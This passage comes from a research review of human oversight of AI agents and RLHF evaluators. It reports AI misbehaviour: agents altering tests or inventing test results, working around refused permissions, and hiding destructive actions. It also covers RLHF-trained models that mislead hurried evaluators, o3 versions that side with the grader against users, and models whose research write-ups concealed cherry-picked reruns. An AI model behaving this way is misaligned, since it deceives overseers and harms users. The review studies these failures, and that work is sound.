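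Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model had given a wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Looking for contradictions works when a model is confused, but not when it is consistently wrong or skilled at deceiving.

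### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

The participants in that study could not look anything up. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right for 36 of the 48, and were told that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

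The group with these questions finished at 73% and the group without them at 74%, so neither did better than it would have by copying GPT-4. Experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After doing research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This looks like more than reasonable deference, because people who weighed evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they researched them. They should find contrary evidence more often for wrong claims than for true ones. In the conference version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues (2026) quote a participant who had found nothing that specifically disputed a wrong answer: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Finding no contradiction is strong evidence only if the search would probably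 have found one, and a non-expert with 20 minutes to research surgery may well miss contrary evidence that exists.

The study can't establish that seeing GPT-4's answer first caused this, because everyone in the two randomized groups saw it. The easily found sources on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been misleading. Ten other people did the research without any AI answer. Their scores averaged 73% and varied far more than those of the 106 participants in the main study. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards its own 75%, but ten people are too few to be sure.

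### An earlier success reconsidered

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than the model or unaided people did. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for the part that used exam questions: people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-choice questions, and a model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers those 30 and copies the model on the rest, they get 30 + 49 = 79 right. The model alone would get 70, and the person alone would get about 48 by guessing the rest. The pair beats both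 even though the person never evaluated anything the model wrote, and the person would add nothing to a later model that also got those 30 questions right.

In the transcripts, people who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. People did best when they sent none. If cross-examination caused the success, longer conversations might be expected to do better, but harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern even if the questioning helped.

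The explanation also doesn't account for the other half of the experiment, where people had five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time. They could not have known the answers beforehand, yet they still outperformed the model. Accuracy there had no clear relation to the length of the conversation. Some of the original success may therefore have come from real evaluation, at least where people could check the model against a text.

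### When people's labels become the standard

Deference can also distort the measurements developers use to judge a model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some saw labels suggested by a model, and many adopted them. The workers who saw suggestions felt more confident than those who didn't, but were no faster.

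The researchers treated the crowdworkers' majority labels as correct and scored the model against them. The model scored significantly higher when the crowdworkers had seen its suggestions. The task has no answer key, so some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. But the higher score doesn't show whether they did, because the model's suggestions had influenced the labels it was scored against.

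## How people supervise working agents: interviews and usage records

Unlike participants in an experiment, people who supervise working agents usually have other work to do, and nobody checks their judgments against known answers. Interviews and surveys record how these people say they check an agent, and usage records show what they approved. Both are closer to real work than an experiment is, but they rarely show whether an approval was right. Almost all of this research concerns software development, the field where people use agents most.

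### Four shortcuts for reviewing an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. The researchers chose experienced users because they expected any difficulty these people had to be worse for others.

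The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They set limits on what it could touch, drafted a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, though some took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign of trouble. They talked mostly about reviewing the finished code. The agent produced a lot of code, which they understood less well than their own, and they had to recheck all of it each time the agent fixed a fault. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to get through this review.

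Several developers judged the work by the agent's plan. They read and corrected it, then paid little attention to the steps between the plan and the result. A plan is much shorter than the code, and changing a design takes less work before the code exists. The plan is a valid cue if the agent follows it and if a plan would reveal the likely faults. It can reveal that the agent has misread the request, but not that a function crashes on an empty file. Agents also depart from plans. One participant described agents making an important technical decision and then making a different one hours later. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 28 of them, a user's instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model, which can happen when the software compresses a long session.

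Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Developers asked the agent to run the tests and show the results, which take less time to read than the code. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could "treat the source folder as a complete black box". That condition is demanding because the tests have to cover the cases that matter, somebody who knows the requirements has to check them, and the agent must be unable to weaken them. If one agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can enter both. For example, an agent that wrongly applies a discount before tax might write a test that expects the wrong total, and the code would pass. Zhong and colleagues' reports include agents that changed what a test expected instead of fixing the code, and one that made up test results.

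Developers also skimmed, assuming they would notice a serious problem. One looked over the name and inputs of every function before submitting code, and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. Another checked that an analysis had not missed important files. Skimming works for faults that are visible on the surface but fails when the code looks right. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 51% said that problems in plausible-looking code were hard to spot. The people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues also missed most of the errors that could only be found by knowing the reporting rules.

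Skimming is an even weaker check when the text is the agent's own account of its work. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants compared an agent's stated reasoning with its changes and its closing summary, and could easily see that "it did the right thing based on what it said". The changes are evidence of what the agent did, but a match between its summary and its reasoning shows only that its account is consistent. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent reacted to harm it had caused, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent reported no problems right after erasing a file.

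Developers trusted the agent when they worked with languages or libraries they didn't know. One usually had to trust it about libraries they had never used. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias here, but a newcomer to a widely used language may well do best by deferring to the model. This shortcut fails when the model also lacks information about the code, as with a company's private library, and a developer who doesn't know the library is unlikely to notice the failure.

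One participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and was more confident when they agreed. How much confidence this justifies depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If they always err together, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between. A prompt that leaves out a requirement makes both agents more likely to make the same mistake.

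Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because exhaustive review would take more time than developers have. Their participants also adjusted how closely they reviewed code to the stakes, as ecological rationality recommends. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. But nobody checked the approved code, so the interviews can't show how often each shortcut led to a false approval. The developers also mostly gave their agents small tasks, and a plan or summary leaves out more when the agent has worked for hours.

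### What people say they do with permission prompts

An agent can do damage that never appears in the code, so reviewing code is only part of supervising it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. The 107 respondents who answered the questions about permission prompts could select more than one practice.

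| How respondents handle a permission prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Read it carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check which file it names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Salerno and colleagues' respondents used a few cues to decide how closely to check a request. About 77% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they had not expected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant a request that only read files. Such requests are unlikely to damage files, but they can still leak secrets, and restoring a backup does not undo a leak. Leaked secrets were involved in 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents seemed aware of this risk, since 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. They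 can apply that rule only if the prompt shows what the agent is about to read.

Attention also fell with repetition, which is known as approval fatigue. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, "So after that, I stopped caring". Another described skipping all review with three hours left to deliver, then testing the result and shipping it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline and shouldn't count as a stable preference. Software that learned what to allow from such approvals could automatically permit actions that a user had approved only out of tiredness.

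Refusing a request doesn't always settle the matter either. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. An agent may legitimately look for another method, but the user couldn't tell whether the new one respected the limit they had intended.

Among the 203 developers Wu and colleagues questioned, those who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with approval prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily explain this difference. Code reviewers have a finished text to study and can return to it, unlike people answering a prompt.

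Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines in a file, less often approved four of the riskier kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. But of developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can also be sensible. Both surveys rely on people's own descriptions of their attention, which may overstate how careful they are.

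### What a 97% approval rate shows

Usage records avoid that problem. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure, from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click through them by reflex.

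The approval rate alone can't establish whether users review prompts carefully, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and 10 of the commands are dangerous. A careful user refuses those 10, plus 20 harmless ones they wanted done differently. A careless user refuses 30 at random and stops 0.3 dangerous ones on average. Both approve 97% of the prompts.

The rejected plans show that users of this product do push back when they object to something. But rejecting a plan differs from refusing a command. A plan is in ordinary language, comes before any work is lost, and may be safe yet not what the user wanted. So the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure a difference in vigilance, though it is evidence against the idea that users approve whatever they are shown.

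Prompts also give them much less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, most prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line. Only prompts with no context at all are less informative. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code setup.py contains, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully doesn't know what they are approving.

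Even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder, and twenty prompts later ask to publish that folder. Each request looks harmless on its own, so someone who has forgotten the first may not see the problem with the second.

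The 97% also covers only the prompts that users still saw. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by showing 1,053 paid professional testers a request it knew to be dangerous. It hired them through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

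The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode had allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
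| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so in this test they mostly caught commands the check would have stopped anyway.

People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic did not report whether it randomized the position of the planted command. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall refusal rate, because people let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

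With so many testers, the 13.6% figure is accurate to within about two percentage points for people in their situation. It is less clear how closely that situation resembles ordinary work. The code was not theirs, and they had nothing to lose. A tester who assumed the environment was disposable had much less reason to refuse a command than a developer working on a live database. But the testers also knew they were being watched, which might have made them more careful than usual. The result is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command among routine ones, but weaker evidence of how often developers do so on their own systems.

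The comparison with the automated check calls for more caution because the figures appeared in an announcement that the check would become the default for most individual subscribers, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that it beat manual review. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the announcement didn't include how often the check wrongly blocked harmless commands. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the version then in use blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic also wrote there that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

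Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This difference is in the same direction as the test result. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems, where the same mistake does more damage. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the sessions.

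An independent experiment found people much more alert. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. In one condition, 34 participants had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and participants blocked about 60% of these. Refusal rates ranged from 12% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight to 79% for a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

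Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, with the recipient, the data or the amount. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect trouble. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. Overreach is also partly a matter of taste, and letting an assistant ring the airport isn't clearly a mistake. Neither study separates these explanations, but together they suggest that the 13.6% depends heavily on the setting. An employer could change some of these features, such as the wording of a prompt, but making dangerous commands more common would be harder and undesirable.

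### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that more experienced Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. This pattern is more mixed than fatigue from repetition alone would predict, since fatigue should lead the most experienced users to supervise least.

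Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and users who work this way are still supervising the agent. But the figures could have other explanations. The product asked about every action by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be users eventually changing a setting. Users who see every prompt can also stop the agent by refusing one, but once they turn the prompts off, they can only stop it by interrupting. An agent that runs longer between stops also gives users more occasions to interrupt it.

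People seem to interrupt agents mainly to redirect them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interruption works much better for a mistake that unfolds over several minutes, such as building the wrong feature, than for a deletion that takes a second.

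This helps reconcile the February and August findings. A developer can quickly notice that an agent is solving the wrong problem, and reject its plan or stop it halfway, yet still approve a dangerous command. The developer knows what they want built, so a wrong direction is easy to recognize, but judging a command means working out its effects on files and systems they may not have in mind.

It is less clear how many people watch their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants hardly ever did in 2025. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents in 2026, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, but 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. People also appear to supervise less as the work gets harder. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and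 67% on highly complex ones. Two possible reasons are that approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

### When review failed: public reports

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe cases where supervision did not prevent harm, or might not have. They date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Harm had occurred in 158 of the reports, 49 described an attack that somebody had demonstrated, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their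 categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

Inadequate review by the user was among the causes in 105 reports. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, for instance by switching on "YOLO mode", which lets every action go ahead without a prompt. In 31, the user saw a prompt, but it did not describe what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems.

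Zhong and colleagues argue that the two causes are connected, because people switch off prompts that interrupt them constantly and tell them little. People may also switch off security settings that get in their way. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Switching off a bothersome check is a satisficing decision that works well on most days but does harm on the rare day when the check would have mattered. Among the harmful cases in which Zhong and colleagues could judge recovery, 40% involved data that the user never fully recovered or another irreversible effect.

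These counts are not rates, because people don't report uneventful sessions. They are also more likely to post on a forum about a wiped drive than about a file that an agent quietly altered, so harm that users never noticed is almost certainly under-represented. Many of the reports involve causes outside the user's control. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software around it, such as filters that blocked one deletion command but not another with the same effect, contributed to 218. In many of these cases, a more attentive user would have had no permission prompt to refuse.

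## What models learn from hurried approval: training experiments and a released model

Researchers can't tell what a model learns from training on human approval just by studying preference records or experiments on which cues sway people. They need versions of the model from before and after that training, people to judge both under a time limit, and an answer key. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the first systematic test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

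### Three minutes for a long passage

The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its answer. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

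People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of its about 5,000 tokens once would take roughly 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

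Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on such arguments in an earlier experiment, and once with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. The people in the earlier experiment had no time limit, so in the first case only the final judges were hurried.

No large set of human verdicts existed for the programs, so the researchers built a substitute for them. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The substitute therefore rewarded a program for passing the two simplest of the problem's own tests, defined as those the model's programs had passed most often before RLHF. It correlated with people's later verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). True correctness correlated with the later verdicts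 at only 0.49.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming, reward from two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

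Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The bottom row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it compares how convincing their wrong outputs were. With the first reward, people judging the reading answers did worse than chance.

Evaluators tried at least as hard when checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's work, although with so few people the average increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

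Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models were correct more often, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this training did not improve the models' arguments, so evaluators often chose "unsure" even when the model had picked the right answer.

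### The cues that stopped working

Before RLHF, a simple test was a good shortcut for judging a program, because an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Presumably it had learned to handle simple inputs in general, and hurried people tend to test simple inputs. On one problem, the evaluator's tests caught the earlier model's wrong program, which passed 58.3% of the full test set, but missed the RLHF-trained model's wrong program, which passed only 26.8%.

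Training also made evaluators' other habits less useful. They often looked first for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, but the trained model wrote fewer of these. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more branching, which made them harder to follow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied more on testing, the check that training had weakened most directly.

In the reading task, the trained model's arguments had features that people associate with a sound case, such as statistics, quotations and consistent reasoning. Both the trained model and the earlier version made up evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After reading an argument with invented figures, one evaluator wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that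 the answer is correct".

These results best support selection, one of the three routes by which a model can come to exploit its evaluators. Training strengthened whatever behaviour earned reward, and the experiment gives no evidence that these small models represented who would judge them.

A test of a lie detector fits this reading. Wen and colleagues used a probe, a simple program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector which finds planted deception will also find errors that selection has made convincing.

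### What the reading model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the training setup gave the reading model no fair chance to learn the right answers. The software cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, which they used to compare the cut passages with the full ones, judged that 86% to 88% of the cut passages lacked information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage.

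With these restrictions, the reading model could raise its score mainly by making its arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and justifying that choice.

They then corrected the version that used general human preferences. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Training on human preferences can therefore improve correctness substantially, at least when the model and the reward model both have the evidence.

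When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The original decline seems to have depended partly on the older model or how the researchers prompted it, as well as on whether the evidence was visible.

The critics did not have people judge the new outputs, so their results don't show how convincing the remaining errors were. Suppose those errors became as convincing as in the original experiment, where the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Evaluators would then catch a smaller share of errors, but because the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, false approvals would still drop from about 24 in every 100 answers to about 20.

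Wen told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the full story either. They reply that those judges had other information to go on. The original design is a somewhat plausible picture of hurried review, since someone with three minutes can't read 5,000 tokens. But human evaluators could at least search the passage for a quotation, and a developer would normally let the model read the text it is questioned on. The reading result is best taken as a worst case, in which training can improve persuasion but has almost no way to improve accuracy.

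The programming result holds up better, although the software also cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. The limit is a weaker explanation for why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests, because the reward for passing simple tests explains that directly. The critics did not rerun this part, so nobody has measured how much the cut-off prompts and the token limit affected the result.

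This result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The training rewarded programs using a rule that imitated how people check them, not actual human ratings. A developer with 34 tests would usually reward passing all of them. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward is as shallow as the evaluators' check. This is most likely in work where no fuller check exists.

Both original models had seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are now old. A stronger model would make fewer errors on the same problems, but the errors it did make might be harder to find. Only a new study with human evaluators could show which effect is larger.

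### How a trait spreads along with reward

Selection can spread a trait that earns no reward itself, as long as it tends to appear in outputs that do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Let *t* be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the factor by which a step of training multiplies that answer's probability. The probabilities must still add up to one, so *w* averages 1, and

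$$\text{change in the share of answers with the trait} = \text{covariance of } w \text{ and } t$$

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain statistics, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.4 and that of every other answer by 0.9. The share with statistics rises to 0.2 × 1.4, or 28%, and the share without falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The covariance is 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, which equals the rise of eight percentage points. The equation gives the same result whether the reward model scored those answers higher for their statistics or for something else about them.

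*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests this in a simulation where the model is a table of probabilities for a fixed set of outputs. Every run used the same reward, which depended on a hidden quality, but the runs varied how common a trait was at the start and how it correlated with quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality spread, those that correlated negatively declined, and a trait absent from every output could not spread.

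The reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment already made up evidence before RLHF, so training could reinforce an existing habit. This suggests that developers could look for troublesome habits before training and check whether outputs that show them tend to get high scores. However, language models rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero, so a habit that never appears in a small sample may still turn up during a long training run.

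In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The method quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training setups. They want to find the pressures behind harmful traits so that developers can remove the cause. In principle, the method could show whether a model learned to flatter users because flattery earned reward or because it accompanied something else that did.

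Training can also spread a habit of thinking about the grader. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reasoning about reward is before training, the more varied the tasks must be for it to dominate afterwards. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The toy model supports the idea that selection can produce a tendency to please the grader, but only experiments on real models can show whether it does.

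### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for this tendency in versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during one training run. To change what a model believed about its grader, they trained copies of each version further on invented documents. Stating the belief in a prompt might not have worked, because a capable model could disbelieve it or recognize a test. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

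The copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The late version's two copies broke it 87% and 9% of the time, compared with 40% and 24% for an earlier version's. The model's beliefs about its grader therefore had a much larger effect later in training.

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. In the earlier version, both sets of documents lowered the rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any text about honesty makes a model somewhat more honest, so they rely on the difference between the copies.

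They repeated the comparison with coding style choices, such as whether to put text in single or double quotes. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, so training hadn't simply made the model more responsive to the documents.

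Højmark and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Changing the belief shifted the ordinary version's behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests.

Some transcripts show the reasoning openly. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late o3 version decided to ignore the user. The researchers picked such examples for their clarity. In tests designed to reveal the tendency, the two versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to suit it in 39% to 42%, so someone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed some cases.

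These experiments are the best evidence for the route in which a model learns to please its grader, because they changed the model's belief and observed the effect. They don't show that o3 treats people this way. The grader in the documents was automatic, and the versions of o3 came from capability training, without the safety training that OpenAI gives a model before release. A model that tracks what an automatic grader rewards might do the same with a human reviewer, but that is an inference.

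Training of this kind doesn't always have the effect, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but we can't safely assume that every model trained with such rewards becomes a reward-seeker.

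### Write-ups that oversold the research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a reviewer would have been wrong to start from the AI system's report, as reviewers often do. Epoch asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method, and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. Epoch then compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

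Epoch excluded gains that didn't count and adjusted for slower training. By that measure, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Fable 5 achieved none, but both write-ups implied success.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method is useless. Fable 5's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

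The write-ups also explained their methods in detail, although those methods did little. They barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the methods. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer who checked each sentence might therefore have found nothing false. Epoch's researchers discovered the problems by examining the results and the models' records of their work.

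The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, so selection without any awareness doesn't fully explain this case. The models may have been trying to satisfy the grader or to deceive the reader. Owen and Bye consider it unclear how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence. Epoch didn't train the models or vary their rewards, so we can't tell from this test whether human approval taught them to write this way.

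GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably learned about the human technique in training, later got the highest score. It partly rebuilt that technique, but its write-up left this out. A reviewer who didn't know the original paper could easily have credited the model with a discovery.

### An update that users liked

The clearest case from a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

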